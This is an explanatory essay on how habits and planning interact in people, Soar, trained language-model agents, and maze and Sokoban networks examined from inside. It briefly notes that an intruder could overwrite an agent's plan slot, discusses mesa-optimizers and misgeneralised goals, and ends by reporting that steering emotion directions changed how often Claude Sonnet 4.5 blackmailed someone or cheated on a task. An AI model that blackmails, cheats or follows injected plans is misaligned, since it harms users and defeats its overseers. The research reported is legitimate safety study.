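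Of the dishes that came to mind, 66% were ones participants liked more than average, but only 49% were better than average for the evening. Their final choices followed the restrictions much more closely, and 85% were rated above average for the evening. Once participants were considering a dish, how much they liked it in general did not reliably predict whether they chose it.

General liking predicted which dishes came to mind almost three times as strongly as eating frequency did (standardized coefficients of 0.34 and 0.12). The researchers had asked another 105 people how often they ate each dish, to check whether favourite dishes come to mind simply because people eat them often. For this habit of thought, at least, value seems to matter more than repetition, which bears on the dispute over whether habits store value or form through repetition alone.

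Food is a messy test because people can search their memory directly for something soft or dry. So the researchers used the months of the year instead, and gave each month a random value from 1 to 12 points. Participants made 132 choices between pairs of months, trying to earn as many points as they could. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The researchers stressed to participants that the earlier points did not matter for this question.

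The points still had a small influence on which months came to mind. Across three experiments with 1,023 people, each extra point raised the odds of a month coming to mind by about 2% or 3%. The months worth the fewest points also came to mind somewhat more than middling ones, perhaps because extremes are memorable. Among the months people considered, the old points had no detectable effect on the final choice, which depended on the third letter. In a further experiment with 1,787 people, the effect appeared when people had gained points from the months but not when they had lost points, so it may depend on past gains.

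In experiments that asked people for something bad, good options often came to mind anyway. When 387 people imagined that someone had offered to cook for them, half had to name the meal they would most want and half the meal they would least want. Liked foods came to mind during the search for a disliked meal more than six times as often as disliked foods did during the search for a liked one. This could be because people know more foods they like. But when 395 people had to recall the best or the worst month from the points game, good months again came to mind more during the search for the worst than bad months did during the search for the best. The researchers call this result preliminary because it combines two rounds of data collection, and only one was significant by itself.

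Habitually good options kept coming to mind even when they were wrong for the task. This suggests that people don't use value as an ordinary search term, because they could then reverse it, as a shopper can look for cars under $20,000 as easily as cars over that price. People were still just as good at choosing from the options that did come to mind. An agent like this can therefore reject a poor suggestion but can't choose an option it never thinks of.

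### When planning comes first

In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) describe a hierarchy in which planning selects habits. In their example, a person evaluates two restaurants, chooses the one across the road, and starts a habitual sequence: walk to the crossing point, look left, cross. The steps follow one another without further decisions. Control then returns to the planner, which can start choosing from the menu.

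In a test of this idea, fifteen people did a two-step task that used the same two keys at both steps. The first key press led to one of two slot machines, and the second played it. Suppose someone presses left, then right, and wins. If "left, right" has become a single unit, they may repeat it on the next trial, pressing right even if they have reached the other machine, where the earlier win is irrelevant. If habit and planning instead compete separately at each step, the second press should not depend on the first in this way.

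After a win, people who repeated their first press also tended to repeat their second, even though they were now at a different machine. They made this second press faster than when they switched keys. Dezfouli and Balleine compared two families of models, and the family that included sequences of presses fitted the choices better, with a probability of 0.99.

They argue that planned sequences could also account for what looks like model-free choice in this task. A planner that had run "left, right" automatically and then seen money might credit the whole sequence without registering which machine had paid. It would then repeat its first press even after an unusual transition, as a model-free controller does.

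The results in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* are harder to explain with action sequences, because repeating a sequence that begins with action 1 would not lead someone to choose action 3. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* also provides direct evidence against the stronger claim. In one experiment, 96 people played for amounts between −5 and 5 points, and the reward screen showed which option had earned the points. A planner using sequences would then take the usual route back to that option. People still tended to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, whichever way they had reached it. They also repeated sequences, so both mechanisms seem to operate in the same task.

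The two arrangements use habit for different jobs, and they go wrong in different ways:

| | Habit picks the goal | Planning launches the habit |
|---|---|---|
| What past experience supplies | The value of aiming for an outcome | A series of steps that runs as a unit |
| What the planner works out | How to reach the outcome | Which series to start |
| Sign in the experiments | After an accidental win, people choose a different action with the same goal | After a win, people repeat the second press at a different machine |
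| Typical mistake | A clever route to something no longer worth having | Outdated steps toward something still worth having |

One agent could use habits both to pick goals for planning and to carry out the resulting plans. The journalist might adopt the goal "obtain interviews" out of habit, work out whom to approach, and then dial the number automatically. In the dissertation *Habits of thought*, which brings together several of these experiments, Morris (2022) concludes that people use stored values to set goals and generate options, but choose action sequences only by planning. Dezfouli and Balleine's data do not rule out that people sometimes use stored values to pick the sequence too. The evidence for each link comes from separate tasks, so the full chain from habit to planning and back to habit is still partly conjecture.

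### Goals the planner never evaluated

Suppose the journalist's editor shows her that readers skip the interviews, and she believes it. The next morning she still adopts her usual goal of getting an interview. When the press office turns her down, she finds a former adviser who can introduce her to the minister. Like the driver who finds a clever detour to the office on a public holiday, she plans well toward an outdated goal. In her case, habit supplied the goal, and she used planning only to work out how to reach it.

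In the food and month experiments, a poor suggestion from habit does less harm because people evaluate the candidates before choosing one. When habit has already selected a goal, people may skip that evaluation. The journalist could stop and ask what today's article needs, but that would be another planning call with its own goal, and something would have to prompt it. If habit prompts it, she will question her goals mainly in situations where doing so has helped before.

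A planner can also serve a value that isn't stated in any goal. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that an agent's values lie partly in how it divides up its options. Suppose the journalist divides her possible sources into the minister, the minister's deputy, the party chairman and "members of the public". She compares the three politicians carefully and treats everyone else as interchangeable. Her articles will favour the powerful even if her only stated goal is to find the most informative source, and better planning over the same four options wouldn't correct this.

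This may be only a shortcut, since nobody can consider every member of the public separately. We can test that by watching what she does when the shortcut leads her to overlook useful information. If she learns that a particular nurse knows more than the minister and starts to think of nurses as a separate group, the old division was probably a convenience. If she keeps passing over people like the nurse, the division is functioning partly as a value.

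An ingenious plan is therefore good evidence that the agent can plan, but weak evidence that it has judged the goal worth pursuing. A better test is to devalue the outcome and see whether the agent still looks for new ways to reach it. That test would not detect the journalist's bias toward politicians, because the bias isn't part of any outcome she aims for. To detect it, an observer would have to change the options she distinguishes and see whether her choices change with them.

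## Two built systems that decide when to plan: Soar and a trained language model

The journalist keeps chasing interviews because nothing prompts her to ask whether she still needs them. Anyone who builds an agent with both habits and a planner has to decide what should prompt it to plan. In Soar, a system for building agents that dates from the early 1980s, planning starts when the agent's rules fail to settle what to do next. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) used rewards from a game to train a language model to decide for itself when to plan.

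### How Soar chooses what to do

Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning it provides fixed machinery for memory, decisions and learning, and a programmer adds the knowledge for a particular task. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, began it with his students John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) lists robots, computer games and large simulations among its uses.

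Most of a Soar agent's know-how consists of condition-action rules about operators. An operator is anything the agent can do, from turning a robot to adding two numbers. Some rules propose operators, others compare the proposals, and others carry out the operator that Soar selects. For example, a robot fetching an object may have a rule that proposes moving forward whenever the object is in view, straight ahead and out of reach, with nothing in the way. If someone steps in front of the robot, the rule's conditions no longer hold, so Soar withdraws the proposal.

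All the rules that match the situation fire at once. Rules that compare operators produce preferences, such as "this operator is best", "this one is better than that one" or "reject this one", and a fixed procedure with no knowledge of any task uses them to select an operator. As long as the rules are enough to select one, the agent acts on contextual heuristics alone, though a programmer may have written these rather than the agent learning them.

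Sometimes the rules propose no operator, propose several without settling which is best, or select one that no rule can carry out. Laird calls each of these an impasse. Soar responds by opening a subgoal, a separate workspace in which the agent tries to supply the missing knowledge. There it can examine the situation that caused the impasse and select operators in the usual way, but it can't move the robot directly. If it reaches another impasse, Soar opens another subgoal inside the first.

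Soar has no separate planning module. In a subgoal, an agent can look ahead, but it can also do other things, such as remember. Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom (1996), in *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition*, model a baseball pitcher, Joe Rookie, whose rules propose both a curve ball and a fast ball. In the subgoal, the model retrieves a memory of a windy game in which Joe threw a fast ball to a left-handed batter and gave up a home run. Today is also windy and the batter is left-handed, so the model chooses the curve ball.

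*Soar* (Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird, 1987) describes the system's original design in detail. The programmer provides the initial task, such as solving a sliding-tile puzzle. Soar creates every later goal itself, and only when it reaches an impasse, a point where its rules don't determine what to do next.

### From an impasse to a new rule

In an example from the Soar manual, three blocks, A, B and C, stand on a table. The task is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. Six moves are possible at the start, since each block can go on either of the other two.

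The program supplied with the manual never plans. Its rules mark the moves as equally good, so Soar picks among them at random. This is the wrong mark to use when nobody has worked out which move is best. As Soar's *Planning and Learning* explains, a programmer who wants the agent to plan should remove it and add some general rules for comparing operators. That tutorial makes the change in a puzzle about water jugs. With the same change in the blocks task, the first decision could go like this:

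1. The rules propose all six moves and prefer none of them. Soar reaches an impasse and opens a subgoal to find the best move.
2. In the subgoal, the agent picks a move to evaluate, say B onto C. It makes a copy of the situation and carries out the move in the copy.
3. The copy now has B on C and A on the table, which is not yet the goal. Three moves are possible from here and no rule prefers one, so Soar opens a second subgoal inside the first.
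4. The agent tries these moves in further copies. Putting B back on the table recreates the starting position, which a rule counts as failure. Putting A on B completes the tower.
5. A onto B is therefore the best move in the imagined position. This puts B onto C on a path to the goal, so it receives a "best" preference in the real position.
6. That preference resolves the original impasse. Soar deletes both subgoals and the copies, and moves B onto C without evaluating the other five moves.

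The learning mechanism, called chunking, then saves the agent from repeating the search. Soar keeps a record of the rules that fired in the subgoal. It works back from the result to find which facts about the original situation the result depended on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. In English, the new rule might be:

*If three blocks stand clear on the table, the goal is a tower of the first on the second on the third, and a proposed move puts the second on the third, then that move is best.*

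Soar replaces particular objects with variables, so the rule can apply to other blocks in the same arrangement. The next time the agent faces this choice, the rule fires, so no impasse occurs and the agent doesn't plan. According to Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, chunking can compress hundreds of rule firings into one for some agents, but programmers have to switch it on.

A rat needs long training before it will keep pressing a lever after the reward has been devalued, whereas a Soar agent can acquire a habit after deliberating once. In Joe's case, remembering one home run is enough to produce a rule for preferring the curve ball to left-handed batters on windy days.

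### When the new rule is wrong

Chunking stores the solution the search finds, even if it is a poor one. Suppose the agent had begun by evaluating the move of B onto A. It could still finish the tower from there by moving B onto C and then A onto B, so an agent that settles for the first route it finds would learn to prefer a wasted move. The Soar tutorial describes a related problem in the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, where a boat has to carry both groups across a river safely. A rough estimate of progress makes the search much faster when chunking is off, but it makes performance worse when chunking is on, because the estimate's occasional errors become permanent rules.

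A new rule can also be too general. In one version of that puzzle, the agent considers sending one missionary across from a bank with two missionaries and two cannibals. That would leave the cannibals in the majority there, so the agent learns to reject the move. But the new rule doesn't require that the missionary travel alone, so it also rejects sending one missionary with one cannibal, which is safe and leads toward the solution. The program may then stop partway through. The error comes from the programmer's original rules, which never checked whether anyone else was in the boat.

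The errors matter more because a wrong rule, when it fires, can prevent the impasse that would have exposed it. Soar plans when preferences are missing or in conflict, so it doesn't plan when a wrong rule produces a clear preference. The stakes also don't affect whether an impasse occurs, although people plan more when there is more to win.

Whether a learned rule would still apply after outcome devaluation depends on how the programmer represents the goal. In the tutorial's method, the goal is an object in the agent's memory, and the search compares each imagined position with it, so the goal becomes a condition of the new rule. If the programmer asks for a different tower, the rule no longer matches and the agent plans again. In the manual's program, the goal exists only inside a rule that recognizes the finished tower. A planner that relied on this rule would learn new rules whose conditions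 covered only the blocks, and those rules would keep recommending moving B onto C after the programmer changed the goal.

Soar can also learn from reward. Its numerical preferences are stored values like those of a model-free controller, and they influence a choice only when the other preferences don't settle it. Planning can set a numerical preference's starting value, which later rewards adjust. Soar thus implements a mechanism that has been suggested for the brain, in which planning helps to train the habit system.

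None of this makes a Soar agent a hybrid in the full sense. A programmer could write rules that judge every operator by how much it contributes to one goal, which would produce something close to a fixed-objective agent that saves effort. The programmer could also give a robot separate rules for recharging, greeting visitors and tidying up, with no common measure of their worth. Impasses and chunking would work the same way in both agents.

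### A language model with a slot for its plan

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) reviews how agents built on language models descended from Soar and similar systems. Language-model agents rarely have anything like an impasse, because a language model can always produce some next action. ReAct, a common method, prompts the model to reason before every step. Paglieri and colleagues wanted an agent that would plan at only some steps, without a separate component to choose which.

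They describe their agent as three policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing an output from what the agent has in front of it. Here c is the context, which contains recent observations and actions, and p is a plan written in ordinary English:

- The decision policy, φ(d | c, p_old), chooses whether to write a new plan (d = 1) or keep the old one (d = 0).
- The planning policy, ψ(p_new | c, p_old), writes the new plan if there is to be one.
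- The acting policy, π(a | c, p), chooses an action a, given whichever plan is now current.

A single language model decides whether to plan, writes the plan, and chooses the action, all in one output. If the output begins with a marker that opens a plan, the model has decided to plan, and the software stores the text that follows as the current plan. If the output contains only an action, the old plan stays in place. A new plan replaces the old one in the context, so the agent has one plan at a time, in readable text.

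A new plan is worth writing if it improves the agent's prospects by more than it costs. Paglieri and colleagues call the improvement the planning advantage:

A_plan = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)]

V is the reward the agent can expect from here on if it follows a given plan. E stands for the average over the plans that the model might write. The cost has three parts:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

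C_tokens is the penalty for generating text, in proportion to its length. C_latency is the penalty for delay, which is zero in a game that waits for the player. C_noise is the penalty for changing course too often. The researchers model it as k · f · (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k sets the scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent is following a plan to gather wood when a skeleton appears. The old plan is now worth 3 points and a new one would be worth 4 on average, so the planning advantage is 1. Writing the new plan takes 100 tokens (pieces of words), and each subtracts 0.002 points, for a total of 0.2. If the agent plans on a quarter of its steps, with a plan quality of 0.6 and k = 1, the noise cost is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The two deductions add up to 0.3, which is less than the advantage of 1, so the agent should plan.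 One step later, another new plan might raise the expected reward only from 4 to 4.1. The deductions would still be 0.3, more than the gain of 0.1, so the agent should keep its current plan. An agent that planned at every step would do even worse, because its noise cost would rise to 0.4.

The agent never does this calculation. Training adjusts the model toward outputs that earn more reward, in the hope that it will learn to plan roughly when the calculation would favour planning. Kool and colleagues similarly suggest that people learn from experience which situations call for planning.

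### How often to plan

Paglieri and colleagues used two environments. In the first, a graph search, the agent moves between connected points to reach a target. It sees only the connections near its current position, so it often runs into dead ends. The second is Crafter, a survival game inspired by Minecraft, in which a player gathers food and materials, makes tools and fights off creatures to unlock 22 achievements. The agent receives written descriptions of its surroundings.

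They first tested Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with no training for either task, on 100 random versions of each. They told it either never to plan, to plan at every step, or to plan at fixed intervals. It did best in both environments when it planned at an intermediate frequency. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step doubled back most often, which fits the idea that too much planning makes an agent keep changing its plans. The agent that never planned also doubled back often.

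When asked to plan "only when necessary", the model tended to plan always or never, so the researchers turned to training, using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model first produced 1,024 stretches of Crafter play, with a new plan every 2 to 12 steps. One copy of the small model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions, while another learned the same actions with the plans removed. The researchers then trained both copies with reinforcement learning in the game, along with comparison models that had skipped the imitation stage.

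These are the results in Crafter:

| Model and training | When it plans | Reward | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, no training for the task | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, no training for the task | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, no training for the task | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, reinforcement only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
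| 8B, imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8B, imitation only | When it chooses | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8B, imitation and reinforcement | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation and reinforcement | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

After both stages of training, the small model did slightly better than the large one's best result, with 85% fewer tokens. But when trained by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of planning to imitate, the model that could choose when to plan wrote a great deal and did worse than the one that never planned.

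The case for an ideal middle frequency is weaker than the first results suggest. The large model gained only 0.036 from planning every four steps, which used about twenty times as many tokens as never planning. Without training, the 8B model did worse in Crafter the more it planned. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the graph search when it never planned, or planned about once at the start, than when it planned more often. The researchers suggest that the search was too easy for Gemini to need plans. The best frequency seems to depend on the agent and the task, which is a reason to let the agent learn how often to plan.

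Google had already trained Gemini to open its reasoning with certain markers. The researchers turned this reasoning off, but in Crafter the model sometimes confused their planning marker with the ones it was trained to use. This confusion accounted for part of its poor performance when it planned at every step. Prompting a commercial model like this to plan therefore adds to its existing reasoning habits.

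### Whether the trained agent plans at the right moments

The trained agent seems to plan in response to events. In one game, its food and health ran low while it was working on something else, and it wrote a new plan to find food. Once it had recovered, it planned to make better tools. Another language model, used as a judge, rated 20% of the agent's plans over 100 games as completed within 15 steps and another 41% as dropped for a good reason, such as a new threat. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 16% and 35%. After it, about two plans in five still fitted neither description.

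The comparison between planners and non-planners doesn't isolate the value of planning during the game. A model that imitates plans as well as actions learns from more text, and the plans explain what the actions are for. It might therefore play better even if it wrote no plans during the game. An additional experiment, in which the researchers penalized the agent for each token of planning, gives this some support. The agent planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed.

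Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the practised agent had absorbed its planning into the network's weights. If so, something like chunking had happened, though nobody can read a network's weights the way a programmer can read Soar's new rules. It is also possible that the plans were contributing little by then.

Penalties, including those for planning too often, had earlier led agents to stop planning altogether. The researchers dropped these penalties from the main runs, so the token penalty in their formula had no direct effect on the agent in the table, which learned when to plan from the game's rewards alone.

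Soar and the trained agent should behave differently in a situation unlike any they have met. Few of a Soar agent's rules will match, so it is likely to reach an impasse and start planning. The language model plans when the context resembles those in which planning has helped before, so in an unfamiliar setting it may carry on with an outdated plan. Soar's trigger for planning is also easier to inspect, since a programmer can look up which preferences were missing. An observer has to infer the language model's trigger from many games.

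### Plans from someone else

The researchers also wrote plans themselves and used them in place of the agent's own. Following these plans, the agent found iron, placed a crafting table and a furnace, made an iron pickaxe and collected a diamond, which completes the game. Getting the diamond took about 20 attempts, but no agent had managed it alone. In another game, a human plan led the agent to walk into a cave and seal itself in with a stone for the night, which the researchers had not seen in any training run.

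The agent followed human plans more reliably after reinforcement learning than before it, even though all the plans used in that training were the model's own. Training had rewarded the acting policy for carrying out whatever plan was in the context. The plan slot works somewhat like Carlsmith's goal slot, since changing its contents redirects the agent's behaviour but doesn't change the agent's skills.

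This helps an overseer, who can read the current plan and replace it. But it also means the agent's competence isn't evidence of where the plan came from. A habit, a user or an intruder with access to the context might have supplied the plan, and the acting policy has no obvious way to tell which.

The published examples don't show how far this goes, because the human plans all helped with the game. The acting policy had learned to follow plans and to earn points, and following a plan to get a diamond does both. A more informative test would give the agent a plan that would lose it points, such as walking away from a diamond within reach. If it walked away, the plan would be directing its behaviour. If it took the diamond, some of its goals would lie outside the slot.

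One reward from the game trained all three policies, so deciding to plan, writing the plan and acting on it all improved toward the same goal, as habit and planning do in Daw, Niv and Dayan's model. Paglieri and colleagues' agent learned when to call on its own planning, all within a single network. It had no second drive that could call the planner for a different purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether the arrangement would still work with one.

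## Trained networks examined from inside: goals in a maze and plans in Sokoban

Paglieri and colleagues could read their agent's plans because it wrote them in English. Most trained networks don't write out plans, and an observer can't easily tell from behaviour alone whether a network is planning or following a well-practised habit. Researchers have looked inside two small game-playing networks and found something like a goal in one and something like a plan in the other.

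### Cheese or the corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. Shard theory, which holds that training builds many drives, each tied to particular situations, instead of one goal, motivated the study. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the corner earned about as much reward as heading for the cheese. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. The network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes passed the turn that led to it and continued toward the corner.

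The researchers collected 5,239 mazes with a fork where the route to the cheese leaves the route to the corner. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The distances were from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line.

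Straight-line distance is the most revealing of these. The mazes have no loops, so only one route leads from the fork to the cheese, and an agent weighing the cheese against the effort of reaching it should care about the number of steps. Yet straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Cheese that looks close seems to attract the network even when the walk is long, much as a cookie jar attracts someone passing by. A single-objective agent that was bad at judging distances might behave the same way, so the statistics support context-dependent goals but don't prove them.

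About halfway through its computation, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly lines up with the maze. In 11 of them, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their contents with values from other mazes. The swap changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese, though they must carry a little other information.

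When the researchers raised just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to 5.5, the network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the network's usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels improved control only slightly, raising the average probability of each step along the route to the target from 0.647 to 0.695 in mid-sized mazes. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

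These channels don't obviously contain a goal, because they mark where the cheese is, and a network that avoided cheese would need that information too. In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the activations changed when cheese was added to a maze, then subtracted that difference as the network ran. The network became much less likely to turn toward the cheese, but often it behaved as if the cheese weren't there. That looks more like a change to its world model than to its goal. The better evidence for a goal is that the network tends to move toward whatever place the channels mark.

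The study also doesn't show that the network uses search, because Mini and colleagues studied where it goes rather than how it finds the way. The network finds its way through mazes it has never seen, so it must work out routes somehow, but it might do this by looking ahead or by applying simple rules at each square.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no planner or explicit world model, but they did give it a memory that lasts from move to move and three rounds of internal computation, called ticks, before each move.

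The researchers counted the network as planning only if it formed sequences of future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it did. They looked for such sequences with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted which way the next box to leave that square would go (up, down, left, right or never). Another predicted the direction of the player's next step onto the square, with the same five options. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for that square. Probes that read the board directly did far worse, so the probes that read activations weren't simply solving the puzzle themselves.

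Combined over the whole board, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed as the network computed. In one level, the network replaced a short, impossible route for a box with a longer one. In another, it changed which box would go to which target. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, giving the network 15 extra ticks of computation, the decoded plans predicted its later actions more accurately.

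The decisive experiment changed the plans. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and then edited the network's activations to make it take the long one:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the set of 32 numbers for one square, and w is the direction in which the probe had learned to read a particular answer. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for, say, "down" to the first square of the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the network went on to solve the whole level the long way. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size. Each figure covers 200 levels, with results averaged over five probes:

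| Layer edited | Player's route, learned direction | Player's route, random direction | Box's route, learned direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Edits in random directions worked surprisingly often, though success varied widely between directions, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network on the short route. The box result in the third layer is the hardest to explain that way, because random edits there almost never worked. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, so the edit seems to have changed the plan and not just the next move.

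### How the plans form

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, took apart another network of the same design and found that they could read its plans without probes. A "push right" channel, for example, has a high number at each square where a box will later move right. The network's weights build a route in roughly this way:

1. Boxes and targets in the picture create short pieces of route next to them.
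2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time, usually in a straight line, and around a corner when the straight line fails.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two routes for a box conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

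The weights in the second step contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after a push. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4.

The network keeps its plans from one move to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 plan-carrying channels had kept from earlier moves, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also did this to random sets of 37 plan-carrying channels, which lowered the rate by 41.3%. By contrast, the code-writing model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied seemed to work out its next task again from the prompt.

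The researchers conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, the alignment literature's term for a trained system that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning. That seems fair for Sokoban, but the network isn't yet a general-purpose planner, because it can plan for different boards, boxes and targets but only to get boxes onto targets. Like the journalist's bias toward politicians, its preference for short routes lies in how the planner works rather than in a stored goal. Every move slightly reduced the network's reward in training, yet the numbers in its plans don't represent a route's length. The planner usually picks short routes because they connect to a box sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

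Neither Sokoban study found a separate process that decides when to plan, since the network computes its plans at every move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest thing, a habit that training encourages. The network often paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it more computation before it pushes a box. So a learned habit can give a planner more time, even if the planner was already running.

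### Whether the labels fit

A sceptic could say that "goal" and "plan" are the researchers' names for patterns that merely correlate with behaviour. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its future output perfectly, but the model would have nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give this example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and argue that only causal evidence can establish planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) adds that probes can mislead about how much information a model's internal states share, even in simple test cases.

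The Sokoban work gives the sceptic some support. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the network's action by editing either the channels they had identified or the directions that earlier probes had found. For the player's movements, editing the channels worked 53.2% of the time and editing the probe directions worked 20.7% of the time. For boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. The probes had picked up some channels that merely correlated with the plan.

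The problem is clearer in language models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families on rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could often predict the rhyme that would end the second line. They then replaced the model's internal state at the line break with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, though this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched. They kept relying on the rhyming word in the first line and hardly used the information that the probe had found at the line break.

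A failed edit doesn't prove that a plan is absent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move across a grid to a goal square. They could decode the rough position of the goal from the model's activations and, with less success, its next few moves. Editing a single layer at the positions where they had read this information didn't change the model's behaviour. Editing all layers at once did, but only at the text describing the grid or just before the action. The plan may be spread across many layers, or the decoded version may not be the one the model uses.

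Successful interventions show that particular activations cause behaviour rather than merely correlate with it, but they don't settle the dispute between goal realism and goal reductionism. A realist can point out that changing one activation sends the maze network to a new place. A reductionist can reply that the network hardly has one distinct goal, since it has at least 11 overlapping components that track the cheese and a separate pull toward the corner.

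### Looking for a drive that calls a planner

The maze network has goals that depend on context, but nobody has shown that it searches. The Sokoban network plans, but always for the same kind of goal. In a hybrid agent, context-dependent goals would call on planning, and none of these studies shows that happening inside a single network. Some recent work on language models comes closer to showing this.

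There is good evidence that language models sometimes plan a few words ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line was about grabbing a carrot. Before writing the second line, the model represented the word "rabbit", and changing that representation altered the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar circuits in other models.

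Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it causes the model both to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" instead of "a". Suppressing that representation made "an" less likely. In couplets, however, the models aimed for a rhyme without clearly shaping the rest of the line to fit it. The researchers conclude that models this size learn to plan separately for different tasks rather than using one mechanism for all of them. Such a model has planning habits, but not yet a planner that any drive could call. Planning increased with model size in the experiments, and these models are small by the standards of late 2026, so larger ones may differ.

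*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that habits can call on reasoning. It compares base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to reason through problems before answering. It sorts the reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result, setting a subgoal or backtracking. For each kind, it identifies a direction in the base model's activations that produces that kind of step when added. The base model then solved maths problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. Wherever the two models predicted different next words, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add.

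With models trained by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model. On a test of school arithmetic problems, for instance, additions at under 12% of tokens raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's score from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for its reasoning counterpart. In two models the researchers tested further, choosing the kind of step at random cut the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. The method closed only about 11% of the gap for models that had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while imitation teaches new ones.

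This is close to the idea of contextual heuristics that call on reasoning, but the experiment may overstate how much of the improvement comes from timing. The additions happen where the reasoning model would have written something different, so they also give the base model information about where it may be going wrong. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found that a base model and its reasoning version shared a representation linked to backtracking, but strengthening it made only the reasoning version backtrack. A model can apparently have the parts of a skill without being able to use it on cue. Venhoff and colleagues used problems that came with a goal, so their work is evidence about what triggers reasoning, not about what supplies its goal.

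Language models also contain something like drives. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, identified directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as calm and desperation. These directions become active in fitting situations, as when a user's message about an eviction notice activates "desperate", and they also affect the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used the results to give each activity a chess-style rating. Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. In other experiments, adjusting emotion directions changed how often the model blackmailed someone or cheated on a task.

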